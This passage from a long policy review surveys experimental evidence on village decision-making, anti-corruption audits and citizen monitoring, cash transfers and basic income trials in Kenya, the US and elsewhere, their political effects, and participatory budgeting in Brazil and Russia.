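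In villages that held meetings, a project that male leaders favoured was more likely to get onto the list, be chosen and come first in the queue, but the leaders' wishes made no detectable difference in villages that voted. Ordinary men's wishes mattered under both methods. Villages that voted also put their projects further from the headman's house. This difference was barely statistically significant, but it did not appear for projects with other funding or in villages where the headman had changed since the projects were chosen.

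Observers at some of the meetings saw why leaders did well there. About 143 villagers came to a typical meeting, while 251 voted in a typical ballot. Half of the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. The council made the final choice alone in 35% of meetings. About 70% of council heads had already belonged to the village elite before the programme arrived, so the election had often confirmed people who were already in charge.

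Leaders could also have steered the choice because they knew more about which projects would work. Beath and colleagues doubt this, because knowing more would not explain why projects ended up near the headman's house. They add that villagers were less satisfied when leaders' preferred projects were chosen. The evidence on satisfaction is weaker, since leaders may get their way most often in villages where other problems make people less satisfied.

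The ballot had limits because the council still wrote the list of projects. Under either method, 40% of the people interviewed said the list left out some important projects. Beath and colleagues also didn't have the money to ask ordinary women what they wanted, and the influential women they did ask were mostly relatives of powerful men.

The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), has the same results for the type and location of projects. Casey adds that the ballots did not speed up the projects or bring households larger benefits, and that the rise in villagers' satisfaction had faded by the final survey. In Indonesia, by contrast, villages chose much the same projects by ballot as by meeting. Secret ballots therefore seem to help most where a small group would otherwise choose, and to affect who decides more than how well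 off people are.

### When nobody is clearly in charge

Elected councils did not always make Afghan villages more honest. In another experiment, which Casey reviews, researchers delivered food aid for needy households and recorded who received it, how much went missing and how many people took part in distributing it. In some villages with elected councils, they asked the council to manage the aid, and in others they asked the customary leaders. They compared both groups with villages that had only customary leaders.

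Councils with a clear mandate got more of the food to the poor than customary leaders did, and did about as well on the other four measures. But in villages where a council existed but nobody had put it in charge, leaders embezzled more of the food and fewer residents took part in the distribution than in villages with no council.

Casey relates this to a theory of the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. If two toll collectors on the same road each keep what they collect, neither cares that his toll discourages the traffic the other depends on, so together they charge more than a single collector would. A village has a similar problem when it has a council and a group of elders but no rule about which is responsible for the food. Simply adding an elected body beside the old one gave residents a second set of leaders to watch and no better way to stop either.

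### Audits and invitations

Olken's road study was also an experiment in preventing theft, covering 608 villages that were about to build roads. The projects already had a local safeguard. Each village received its money in three instalments, and the building team had to explain its spending at an open meeting before the next instalment arrived. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of them belonged to the village elite. In Java it is rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head sent the invitations.

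Olken tried two ways to improve on this. He told 283 villages, chosen by lottery, that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, up from the usual 4% chance, and would read out their findings on the books and the road at a village meeting. In a separate lottery, he chose about two-thirds of all the villages to receive 300 or 500 extra invitations before each accountability meeting. In half of those villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a researcher read out a summary of the replies. Some villages got both the audit and the invitations, and some got neither.

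The audits cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, and the average fall across different calculation methods was about 8 percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so the threat of an audit must have been enough to change people's behavior.

The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, a rise of 40%, and nearly all of them were ordinary residents. But few of the newcomers spoke, and missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Invitations made the meetings somewhat more likely to discuss corruption, but villages took serious action, such as demanding the money back or replacing a supplier, at only about 3% of meetings. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points.

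Although the average effect was small, the invitations cut the share of wages that went missing by 14 to 22 percentage points, while the theft of rocks and gravel continued as before. A labourer who discovers that the project has billed for his unpaid work can ask for his wages. Someone who complains about thin gravel risks making an enemy of the village head and gets only a small part of the benefit of a better road. Economists call this the free-rider problem, in which each person leaves a shared task to others. Residents did know about the materials, since their suspicions rose with the overpricing of materials but were unrelated to the share of wages missing.

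The comment forms worked only when they bypassed local officials. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The comments collected through the heads were also more flattering, probably because the heads gave the forms to people who were likely to praise the project.

### The limits of an audit

Even when villages knew they would be audited, almost a fifth of the spending was still missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as purchases without competing bids or receipts. They rarely had enough proof to prosecute anyone. Public embarrassment seems to have been the threat that mattered, and it had the most effect where voters could act on it. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% in villages whose head faced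 re-election within two years.

Officials also found other ways to benefit. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large differences, since only 30% of households had a member working on the road. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, rather than a wish for trustworthy workers, because officials did not also hire more residents with many other social ties, who should have been just as reliable. Auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not ask who had got the jobs.

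The audits still saved more than they cost. Each cost about $366, including the value of villagers' time at extra meetings, and reduced theft by about $468. A lower chance of an audit, such as one in four, would save more if it deterred nearly as much theft, but Olken did not test this. He also warns that auditors who visit the same villages year after year may start to take bribes, and suggests moving them around.

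In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data and reached a more favorable view of the residents. They grouped the invitations with the comment forms and separated the villages that were certain to be audited from those that weren't. The table shows the average share of spending that went missing, using only the forms and invitations that schools distributed.

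| | Usual small chance of audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Where no audit was coming, inviting more residents to the meetings worked nearly as well as an audit, and Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that it was almost three times as cost-effective. When an audit was certain, the invitations had no additional effect. People in audited villages were less likely to attend the meetings, speak or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with any theft.

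This reading calls for some caution because Gonzalez and colleagues split a sample that Olken had not designed for splitting, leaving fairly small groups. Both methods may also have stopped the same easily noticed thefts, in which case adding the second would have had little effect even if nobody had lost interest. But the drop in participation is a warning for any scheme meant to have both strong inspectors and active citizens, because people may stop attending the meetings where they could have learned how the money works.

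### When residents watch for themselves

The best-known success for citizen monitoring comes from Uganda. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson randomly chose half of 50 rural health clinics for a programme in which facilitators showed residents how their clinic was performing, then brought them together with its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, people were using those clinics more, and about a third fewer young children were dying. Casey reports that the gains lasted, and that a cheaper version, which did little more than encourage participation, was less effective.

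Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. Patients received slightly better treatment and were somewhat more satisfied, but the programme did not increase use of the centres or reduce child deaths. The researchers also found no evidence that residents' monitoring had caused the small improvements. Child deaths had fallen sharply across Uganda in the decade between the two experiments, so there may have been less room for improvement. Chance may also explain the difference, because the first experiment had only 25 clinics in each group, and a few unusual clinics could have changed the average a great deal. The larger experiment is the better guide to what a national programme would achieve.

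Two school programs show a similar contrast. In India, giving parents information about their school and tools to test their children did not improve learning. In Kenya, researchers trained parents who served on school committees to interview, recruit and supervise teachers on short contracts. Children learned more, and schools hired fewer of the teachers' relatives. The Kenyan parents could refuse to renew a contract, while the Indian parents mostly had no way to act on what they learned.

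The wages on Olken's roads suggest another approach, which is to give people something specific they can claim for themselves. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues tested this in Indonesia's subsidised rice programme, where village officials often gave eligible families less rice than they were due or overcharged them. In *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (2018), they describe mailing cards to eligible households in a trial that covered more than 550 villages. Eligible households in the card villages received 26% more subsidy, and ineligible households received no less, so the gain came from rice that would otherwise have leaked away. The cards worked better when they stated the official price, and better still when everyone in the village could see who was eligible. Families could then cite the price when they argued with the village head, who knew that their neighbours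 also knew it.

A card like this requires no meetings and little time, but it depends on someone fixing the amount in advance. Few GoBifo villagers knew the size of their village's grant, and a grant for a road or a clinic has no obvious share for each household. Equal payments to everyone are easier to police because anyone can compare what they received with what they were due.

### Theft from cash payments

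Even simple payments depend on the people who deliver them. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began giving farmers cheques, which local officials delivered. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and colleagues told officials in randomly chosen areas that somebody would phone a sample of farmers to ask whether the money had arrived. This reduced the number of farmers who went unpaid by 7.8%. The effect was modest, but the monitoring cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

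A farmer knows better than any auditor whether she has been paid, but an official's superiors can punish him in ways that she can't. Unlike the other schemes, the phone calls combined her knowledge with their power. She did not have to go to a meeting or accuse anyone in public.

In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly disclosed that employees in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo had stolen about $900,000 meant for poor households. The charity pays people through mobile phone accounts linked to their SIM cards. Recipients normally register their own cards, but in this area GiveDirectly had let its staff do it to spare recipients a long journey, and some of the staff used this to take control of the accounts.

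Paying households directly took away the village committee's and the building contractor's chances to steal. It also made theft harder for neighbours to notice. They would see that a road was missing, but only the family would know that its payment had not come, and a family that had never received one might not know that it was due. Telangana's phone checks would not have helped much either, because the calls would have gone to whoever held the SIM card.

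## Does cash give people more control over their lives and their politics?

When a payment reaches the right person, she can decide how to use it without persuading a committee or a chief. Researchers in Kenya and the United States have each run a large trial to see what people do with that freedom. Others have studied whether cash changes how people vote and whom they dare to oppose.

### The same money, paid three ways

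In 2018 GiveDirectly began paying people in Bomet and Siaya, two poor rural counties of Kenya where 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year. A lottery divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, GiveDirectly promised every adult about $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for twelve years, which is enough for basic food and perhaps some school or medical costs. In 80 villages it promised the same payments for two years. In 71 villages it gave every adult about $500 in two instalments two months apart, worth as much as the two years of payments. The other 100 villages got nothing. GiveDirectly paid each of the roughly 23,000 adults separately, so a woman who left her partner could keep her payments.

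Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report on surveys from October 2019 to January 2020. By then the three paid groups had received about the same amount, and only people in the twelve-year villages expected to receive much more. Any differences among these groups therefore reflect when the money came and what people expected, not how much they had received. Faye and his fellow researcher Paul Niehaus are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the team registered its main outcomes in advance.

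The twelve-year villages had 25% more non-farm businesses than the villages without payments. Most of the growth was in shops and other retail, and the businesses' profits almost doubled. People did not work fewer hours in total, but they did less farm work for wages and more work for themselves. Households spent about 5% more, nearly all of it on food. They also reported less depression and more satisfaction with their lives.

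Lump sums expanded business at least as much as twelve-year payments did. Two-year payments expanded it noticeably less, even though people had received the same amount of money. The gap in sales and in the number of businesses between lump sums and two-year payments is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between twelve-year and two-year payments is borderline statistically significant, and the small lead of lump sums over twelve-year payments could easily be due to chance.

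### Saving up for a shop

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a household that cannot borrow and has nowhere safe to save. Its wealth in the next period is

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *R*<sub>t</sub>(*w*<sub>t</sub> − *c*<sub>t</sub> + *y*<sub>t</sub>)

where *w*<sub>t</sub> is its wealth now, *c*<sub>t</sub> its spending, *y*<sub>t</sub> its income including any payment, and *R*<sub>t</sub> what a saved dollar is worth one period later. For ordinary savings *R*<sub>t</sub> is below 1, because the money loses value while it waits. Some households know of a business that would push *R*<sub>t</sub> well above 1, but first they must pay a start-up cost larger than everything they have.

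Suppose a shop costs $1,000 to open. A household that saves $50 of its payments each month, but loses 2% of its savings monthly, will have about $960 after two years. If the payments then stop, it will have spent less for two years and still be unable to open the shop, so it has good reason to spend the money on better food or a new roof from the start. A household with a lump sum can open the shop in the first month. A household with twelve years of payments reaches $1,000 in the 26th month and has almost ten more years of income to stock the shop.

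Many people in the twelve-year villages got a lump sum sooner by joining a rotating savings club, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns to receive all of it. They were far more likely to join one than people in the other paid groups. If 20 members each pay in $50 a month, half of them will have had their $1,000 within ten months. A neighbour with a guaranteed income for a decade is presumably also a safer member. Banerjee and colleagues accept that other models could fit their results, but they think any explanation has to include the difficulty of saving and borrowing.

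The promise of future payments also gave people some security. Mental health improved in all three groups, but less with lump sums than with the twelve-year payments. A lump-sum recipient who had put all her money into a shop had nothing to fall back on if it failed.

The pandemic soon hurt many of those shops. In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses, but were still modestly less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed than people in villages without payments.

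Lump sums are better for starting a business, while monthly payments seem better for eating well and worrying less. Children's exam results improved significantly only in the lump-sum villages, but a measure of children's growth improved only in the villages with two years of monthly payments, where people also ate a wider range of food than in the lump-sum ones. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly therefore overstated the case when he said on Asterisk's panel that lump sums had beaten monthly payments on "basically every indicator". GiveDirectly has since moved towards lump sums, but a government that wants its citizens to be secure as well as enterprising might reasonably choose differently.

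### A thousand dollars a month in America

Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund the American trial. He had argued in 2016 that technology might make a universal income necessary and that somebody should test a smaller version first (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). The non-profit OpenResearch ran the study, which covered 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois from households with incomes below three times the official poverty line. A lottery chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the others got $50 a month. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

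*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. They received $11,400 a year more and earned about $1,800 less, a loss of 16 cents for each extra dollar. Their partners and other adults at home also worked less, which brought the household's loss to 28 cents and left it 72 cents better off for each extra dollar.

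Most of the time people gained went into leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for a job. People's jobs were no better in pay or conditions, though the researchers had expected that the cash might let people hold out for better work. Spells without a job did become longer, by 0.8 months on top of an average of 7.8.

A finance ministry would count the lost working hours as a cost. They are harder to judge as a measure of agency, since an evening at home is a gain for someone who chose it over a late shift. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of such a programme is the wider choice it gives people over their time and money.

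Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that recipients' households spent at least $300 more a month. Everyday goods and services made up the largest part of the increase.

Recipients also planned more. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on agency reports that they were 5% more likely than the comparison group to have a budget and spent about 20 more minutes a month on their finances. By the end, the share who planned to continue their education was 6 percentage points higher. One recipient, Kendra, said, "I feel more in control of my destiny."

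Far fewer people carried out such plans. Recipients were 5 percentage points more likely to have an idea for a business in the third year, but on average no more likely to start one. Black recipients and women did start more businesses, though these subgroup results are more likely than the average results to be due to chance. Recipients were also 3.3 points more likely to be in education or training in the final year, but most of the education results lose statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant rise in degrees.

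The improvement in wellbeing did not last either. Recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year but about the same in the second and third. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that large early improvements in stress and food security also disappeared. Recipients used hospitals more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Inflation cannot explain much of the fading, because it reduced the value of the $1,000 by only about 15% over the three years. It seems more likely that people got used to the money, or that new commitments absorbed it.

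Landry (2024) combined the results of other American pilots and found no appreciable fall in employment or hours on average, and no extra spending on alcohol, drugs or gambling. But many of these pilots paid less, or for a shorter time. A programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year and had no significant effect on work. One in Compton, California, paid about $450 a month for two years, and recipients' other income fell moderately. If larger and longer-lasting payments reduce work more, a permanent dividend might reduce it by more than any of these trials suggest.

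Kenyans used the money to change their work, but most Americans did not. Caitlin Tulloch, GiveDirectly's research director, suggested on Asterisk's panel that Americans who are still very poor often have several problems at once, which cash alone may not solve. She also noted that the American programmes had mostly paid small regular sums, which went on rent, food and childcare. Allardice estimated that a lump sum comparable to the Kenyan one would be between $50,000 and $100,000 for an American. Nobody seems to have tested a payment that large in America, though researchers have given Americans one-off payments of $500 and $2,000 and found no effect on employment.

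### What is left after ten years

Nobody yet knows how much of these gains will outlast the payments. In America the payments ended in late 2023. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues planned, in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, to follow participants until March 2026 to see whether the effects faded, persisted or appeared late.

The longest follow-up of cash without conditions comes from Uganda. In the Youth Opportunities Program, the government gave grants of nearly $400 a person to groups of young people who had proposed to start skilled trades. Four years later, recipients earned more, owned more and worked more in trades such as carpentry or tailoring than people who had not been chosen. According to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), these gains had largely faded by the ninth year, as the other group's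 earnings caught up. In the twelfth year, during the pandemic, men who had received a grant were again ahead of men who had not. They earned 22% more, had about $35 more in savings and were better able to keep their jobs.

GiveDirectly concludes that cash can help people withstand a crisis even when it does not keep them ahead in ordinary times. That may be right, since someone with tools and a trade has more ways to earn a living when one fails. But the conclusion rests on one survey in an unusual year, and the gains GiveDirectly describes are for men. GiveDirectly also has an interest in the result, because it raises money to give people cash. It reports early, unpublished results from Siaya, in Kenya, where households that had received about $1,000 were still spending roughly 12% more than similar households up to seven years later.

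That Kenyan programme also had a permanent benefit, because fewer young children died. A working paper from late 2025, described in Time (2026), found that deaths of infants in recipient households fell by 48%, and deaths of children under five by 45%. Allardice told the magazine that a mother who could pay for transport was more likely to get to a doctor.

### The neighbours' share

The grants in Siaya were also an experiment on the local economy. Recipients could harm people who did not receive grants by bidding up the price of maize, or help them by buying more from their shops. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines these effects in 653 villages, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to over 10,500 poor households between 2014 and 2017.

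A lottery chose which villages got the money. A second lottery set the share of villages that would get it at two-thirds in some areas and one-third in others, so researchers could compare places surrounded by a lot of new money with places surrounded by less. Within the chosen villages, only households with thatched roofs, about one in three, qualified. In the peak year for payments, they amounted to more than 15% of the economy of the villages that received them.

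Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme, about the same increase as among recipients. Most of the non-recipients' extra income came from wages, because local firms were selling more and paying their workers more. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out increased local economic activity by about $2.50.

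Shops and workshops could sell more without raising prices because many had idle time. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends most of the day waiting for customers can serve ten more with the same machine. The same payments might raise prices more in a crowded city where landlords have no empty flats.

The money also came from donors abroad, so nobody in Siaya paid for it. If a government taxed one part of a country to pay another, the taxed part would have less to spend, and the country's overall gain would be smaller. An AI dividend funded by foreign customers of a country's AI companies would be more like the Kenyan case than one funded by taxes on local firms. Even in Siaya, wealth inequality within villages grew slightly.

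### Strings, queues and registers

GiveDirectly's payments and the American ones made almost no demands on recipients, but most government programmes require more. *Cash transfers* (Fotta and Schmidt 2022), a review of work by anthropologists, describes how the systems used to pay people can take away some of the freedom that the money gives them.

In the Peruvian programme Juntos, local managers and school staff added their own conditions to the official ones, and expected women to do supposedly voluntary work such as cooking school lunches or helping to register other recipients. In Colombia, recipients queued at schools for attendance certificates, at hospitals for compulsory check-ups and at banks for the money, sometimes for days, and some then learned that the computers had failed. Women on village committees also give up their time, but unlike these recipients, they get a vote on a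 project in return.

Registers can also expose people. In 2010, after a two-year legal battle, Guatemala published online, in the name of transparency, the names and addresses of people in its cash programme. In South Africa, the private company that registered over 15 million recipients belonged to a group whose other subsidiaries used the data to sell them loans and insurance. Deductions for these sometimes left people with less than their full grant, and some did not know why.

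A universal payment without conditions avoids most queues and all school certificates, but it still needs a register of everybody, and whoever runs it can cut people off.

### Does money bring people into politics?

Richer people vote more than poorer people in most Western democracies. One explanation, which political scientists call the resource model, is that taking part in politics requires money, time and energy that poor people cannot spare. If so, giving poor people money should lead more of them to vote.

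The American trial was a good test of this because the researchers could check official voting records instead of asking participants whether they had voted. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and co-authors, reports that the money made no detectable difference to turnout or other political activity. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual gap in turnout between people whose incomes differ by that much. Trust in government, support for democracy and most policy views did not change either. Recipients came to value work slightly more, and some thought more strongly that people should have to work to qualify for government programmes.

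In interviews, almost all recipients of the $1,000 a month said it had not affected their political involvement. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on politics describes people who avoided politics because they found it angry, stressful or pointless, and the money did not change that. One woman who did become active had met a politically involved friend while volunteering at a clinic.

A basic income in Finland raised voter turnout without making most recipients richer. In January 2017 the government began paying €560 a month for two years to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. This was about what they would have received in unemployment benefit, but they no longer had to report to the employment service, faced no penalties if they stopped looking for work, and kept the money if they found a job. In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024) compared their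 voting records with those of 173,222 other unemployed people, 36% of whom voted in the municipal elections.

Turnout was about 3 percentage points higher among recipients, or some 60 extra voters among 2,000 people. That difference is nearly three times what chance alone would typically produce. Turnout rose by 6 to 8 points among people who vote only sometimes. The increase persisted in a national election held after the payments ended.

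Hirvonen and colleagues think the way the state treated recipients mattered more than the money. Turnout rose among recipients who stayed unemployed but not among those who found a job, even though those with jobs kept the €560 on top of their wages. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because people who find jobs differ from people who do not. But it fits the team's survey evidence that recipients trusted institutions more and felt more able to influence politics. Paying people without checking up on them may teach them that the state regards them as citizens, though the experiment could not separate this effect from better health or less worry.

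The American money came from non-profits, and many recipients had never depended on an employment office, so the trial could not have had this effect. Alaska's oil dividend comes from the state. Hirvonen and colleagues cite a study by Loeffler that compared turnout in Alaska and other states over time and found that the dividend raised turnout. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery because Alaska is a single state and the oil boom that paid for the dividend changed much else there.

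Income may also take a generation to affect voting, so a three-year trial of adults could not detect the effect. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Randall Akee and co-authors studied Native American families who received regular payments from a tribal casino. The parents voted no more than before. But children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults, perhaps because they had stayed in school longer or grown up in calmer homes.

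### Thanking whoever pays

Even if cash does not make people vote more, it may change how they vote. A government that sends out money could win recipients' loyalty and stay in power whatever else it did.

The clearest example comes from Uruguay, where the government introduced PANES, an emergency programme for poor households, in 2005. PANES scored each applicant household on its circumstances and paid those on one side of a cut-off. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households just on either side of the cut-off. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the difference persisted after the programme ended. IDP's *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?* reports a sample of 2,232 families.

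Manacorda and colleagues argue that people know little about what politicians really want, so a payment is useful evidence that the government cares about people like them. A voter who reasons this way has not simply been bought, and is holding the government to account, but only on one issue.

The evidence from Mexico points the other way. Progresa paid mothers in poor rural families if their children attended school and went to the clinic. A lottery decided which villages joined first, so by the presidential election of 2000 some had been receiving money for 21 months and others for only six. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) found that turnout was 7% higher in the villages that had joined early, and the ruling party's share of the vote was 9% higher.

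In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalysed the data. According to Nino Zarazua (2018), the effects vanished once they corrected errors in coding and in matching villages to election results. Their own, much larger experiment on a national health insurance programme also found no effect on support for the party in power.

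Both sets of Progresa villages were receiving money by election day, so the comparison shows only whether a longer time on the programme changed votes. If families elsewhere were also grateful, or expected to join soon, the ruling party could have gained everywhere, and neither experiment would have fully measured that gain.

Imai and colleagues attribute their result to the kind of programmes they studied. Both programmes had fixed rules that politicians could not bend and the support of all the major parties, so voters had no reason to thank one party in particular. PANES, by contrast, was created by a newly elected government. Two countries are too few to prove this explanation, and according to *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, a 2021 review by Araújo of many programmes found that incumbents generally gain votes from them.

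Some of the goodwill may not depend on who pays. In the American trial, recipients liked their state governor slightly more, even though no government had given them the money. They also felt warmer towards people of their own and other races, by about 2 points out of 100. OpenResearch suspects that people in a better mood are kinder to whoever is already in office. A payment that arrived shortly before each election could therefore help the government even if every party had voted for it.

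### Being able to refuse a patron

Payments can also make it harder for politicians to win votes with favors. Clientelism works because a family in trouble can turn only to a local politician for medicine, a job or a truckload of water.

A regular income can make a family's votes more expensive to buy. For example, a mayor's agent might offer $50 for the votes of a family that dislikes the mayor. If the family has no money left for food, the $50 is worth more to it than voting as it pleases. If it already gets $200 a month, the $50 matters less, and the agent has to offer more. He may be able to pay more to a few families, but he probably can't afford to for half the town.

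Gustavo Bobonis, Paul Gertler and colleagues tested this idea in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), with water in place of cash. In the dry northeast of Brazil, politicians have long traded favours, including water, for votes. The researchers used a lottery to decide which households would get a cistern that stores rain for the dry months. Households with a cistern asked politicians for fewer private favours, even a year after the election, and the fall was largest among people who seemed to have a standing arrangement with a politician. Incumbent mayors also lost votes at the polling stations where these households voted. Incumbents usually have the most favours to hand out, so they would be expected to lose votes if people no longer needed those favours.

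Cash grants in Uganda had a similar effect. In *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018), Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala followed up young people who had applied for government grants to enter skilled trades. The government chose 265 of 535 eligible groups by lottery. Four years later, recipients were working 17% more and earning 38% more than the others. They did not reward the ruling party for the grants, and were more likely to join the opposition, campaign for it and vote for it. Blattman and co-authors suggest that people who could support themselves no longer needed the ruling party's favours and felt free to express the views they already held. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the lottery did not directly determine who became independent.

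Nobody could easily take back the Brazilian recipients' cisterns or the Ugandan recipients' carpentry tools, but people living on a monthly dividend might not have that security. A government that could stop a family's monthly payment would have more power over that family than the mayor with his $50. Whether a payment gives people more freedom or less therefore depends heavily on whether an official can decide who gets it. Mexico's fixed rules protected recipients from such decisions, but a program that let local managers add conditions, as in Peru, would not.

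### Nobody to strike with

These studies measure individuals' votes, party memberships and survey answers, and seldom record whether people formed an association, went on strike or forced a council to change its plans. Their design often rules out such collective action by recipients. The 1,000 Americans on the larger payment lived in 19 counties among millions of people who got nothing. Most of them probably never met another recipient, so they could not have organised as a group.

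The Kenyan villages are a better setting, because every adult there received money at once. Banerjee and colleagues did not report on joint action, but one of their results comes close to it. When people in the twelve-year villages gave up paid farm work, the total amount of wage work there did not fall, apparently because people from outside took the jobs. Wages in farming and construction rose, and people demanded higher pay to work on a public works project. There was no strike, but each person could now afford to turn down poor pay, and enough of them did so to affect employers.

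Temporary payments from a charity also cannot show how people behave towards a government that controls their whole income. No American recipient had to worry that protesting might cost her the $1,000, and few could live on it without other work. Most kept a job, along with the connections and bargaining power it gave them. To test what happens without these, a trial would have to eliminate a town's demand for workers, which no researcher could do.

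The rise in Kenyan wages depended on employers still needing workers. A farmer whose labourers leave to open shops has to offer more because somebody must still weed the maize. A dividend would also let a lorry driver turn down bad pay, but if her firm had automated its deliveries, it would have no reason to offer her more.

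## Does participatory budgeting give residents a decision that counts?

Participatory budgeting gives residents a say over public projects such as clinics and streets, which cash transfers don't, but it gives them no money to spend as they choose. At least 11,000 municipalities have adopted it, according to *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2024). Residents' decisions in these municipalities have ranged from choosing a playground to shaping a city's whole investment programme.

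### A year of meetings

Porto Alegre, a city of more than a million people in southern Brazil, began participatory budgeting in 1989, soon after the left-wing Workers' Party won the mayor's office. Each year residents met in their part of the city to say what it lacked, such as paving or sewers, and to elect delegates. The delegates bargained with officials and with one another over a spending plan, which went to the city council. A published formula gave more money to areas with more people and worse services.

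*Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (Beuermann and Amelina, 2014) describes the cycle of six meetings that Russian villages later followed. At the first, residents list their priorities and elect delegates, who draft a budget with officials. The second is for discussing the draft, and at the third the local council approves the final version. At the fourth, residents and officials agree on targets for each service. The fifth, halfway through the year, is for checking progress, and at the sixth the officials report what they did.

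American cities replaced much of the bargaining with a ballot. Four council members started New York's version in 2011, and it had spread to 33 council districts by the time ideas42 (2020), a behavioural science non-profit, described it. In each 11-month cycle, residents suggest projects, volunteers turn the practical ones into costed proposals, and residents vote. In the first round, the vote was legally only advice to the council member, who took the projects with the most votes, up to a total of about $1 million, to the City Council for approval, according to The Nation's *Participatory Budgeting Hits New York City*.

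### Fewer infant deaths in Brazil

The most hopeful evidence comes from Brazil, where participatory budgeting began. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, studied municipalities there between 1990 and 2004. Those that used participatory budgeting matched their spending more closely to what residents wanted. They put a larger share into sanitation and health, and fewer infants died there.

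Touchton and Wampler (2013), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, found a similar pattern in Brazil's largest cities over 20 years, along with a rise in the number of civil society organisations. In their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they estimate that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in cities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years. Sewers and clean water are known to prevent infant deaths, so participatory budgeting could plausibly have lowered mortality by funding them.

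But mayors chose whether to take part, and many belonged to the Workers' Party, which had promised better services for poor people anyway. A mayor who cared about sewers might have laid the same pipes and saved the same children without holding the assemblies. Touchton and Wampler adjust for other political and economic factors, but that can't fully separate the procedure's effect from that of the kind of mayor who adopts it. They also found that the procedure had more effect under Workers' Party mayors, which fits either explanation. The figure for cities with more than eight years' experience may also overstate the effect, because cities where the procedure disappointed people were probably more likely to drop it early.

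### Trials in Russia and Kenya

Beuermann and Amelina ran the first experiment that avoided this problem. In 2006 a new law required every rural settlement in Russia to hold a public hearing before it passed a budget. The experiment randomly assigned 109 settlements in three regions to three groups. In 22 settlements, the new officials got 36 hours of training in participatory budgeting. Another 22 got the same training and two full-time consultants, who stayed for a year and made sure the whole cycle of meetings took place. The remaining 65 got neither training nor consultants.

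Training alone had no measurable effect, although the settlements held the legally required hearings. In settlements with consultants, more residents took part and local tax collection was higher. On average, though, officials' priorities came no closer to residents', and neither spending nor satisfaction changed.

The effects differed greatly between regions. Settlements in Penza had been electing their own governments for ten years before the trial, while those in Adygea and Perm began in the same year as the trial. In Penza, settlements with consultants spent about $30 more per person than comparison settlements on the services residents ranked highest, nearly three times as much. They also collected 78% more local tax per person, and residents' satisfaction with services was 0.37 SD higher. Only nine settlements in Penza had consultants, so the true effects could be much smaller. Still,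 Beuermann and Amelina had planned the regional comparison, choosing the regions to test whether experience of self-government mattered.

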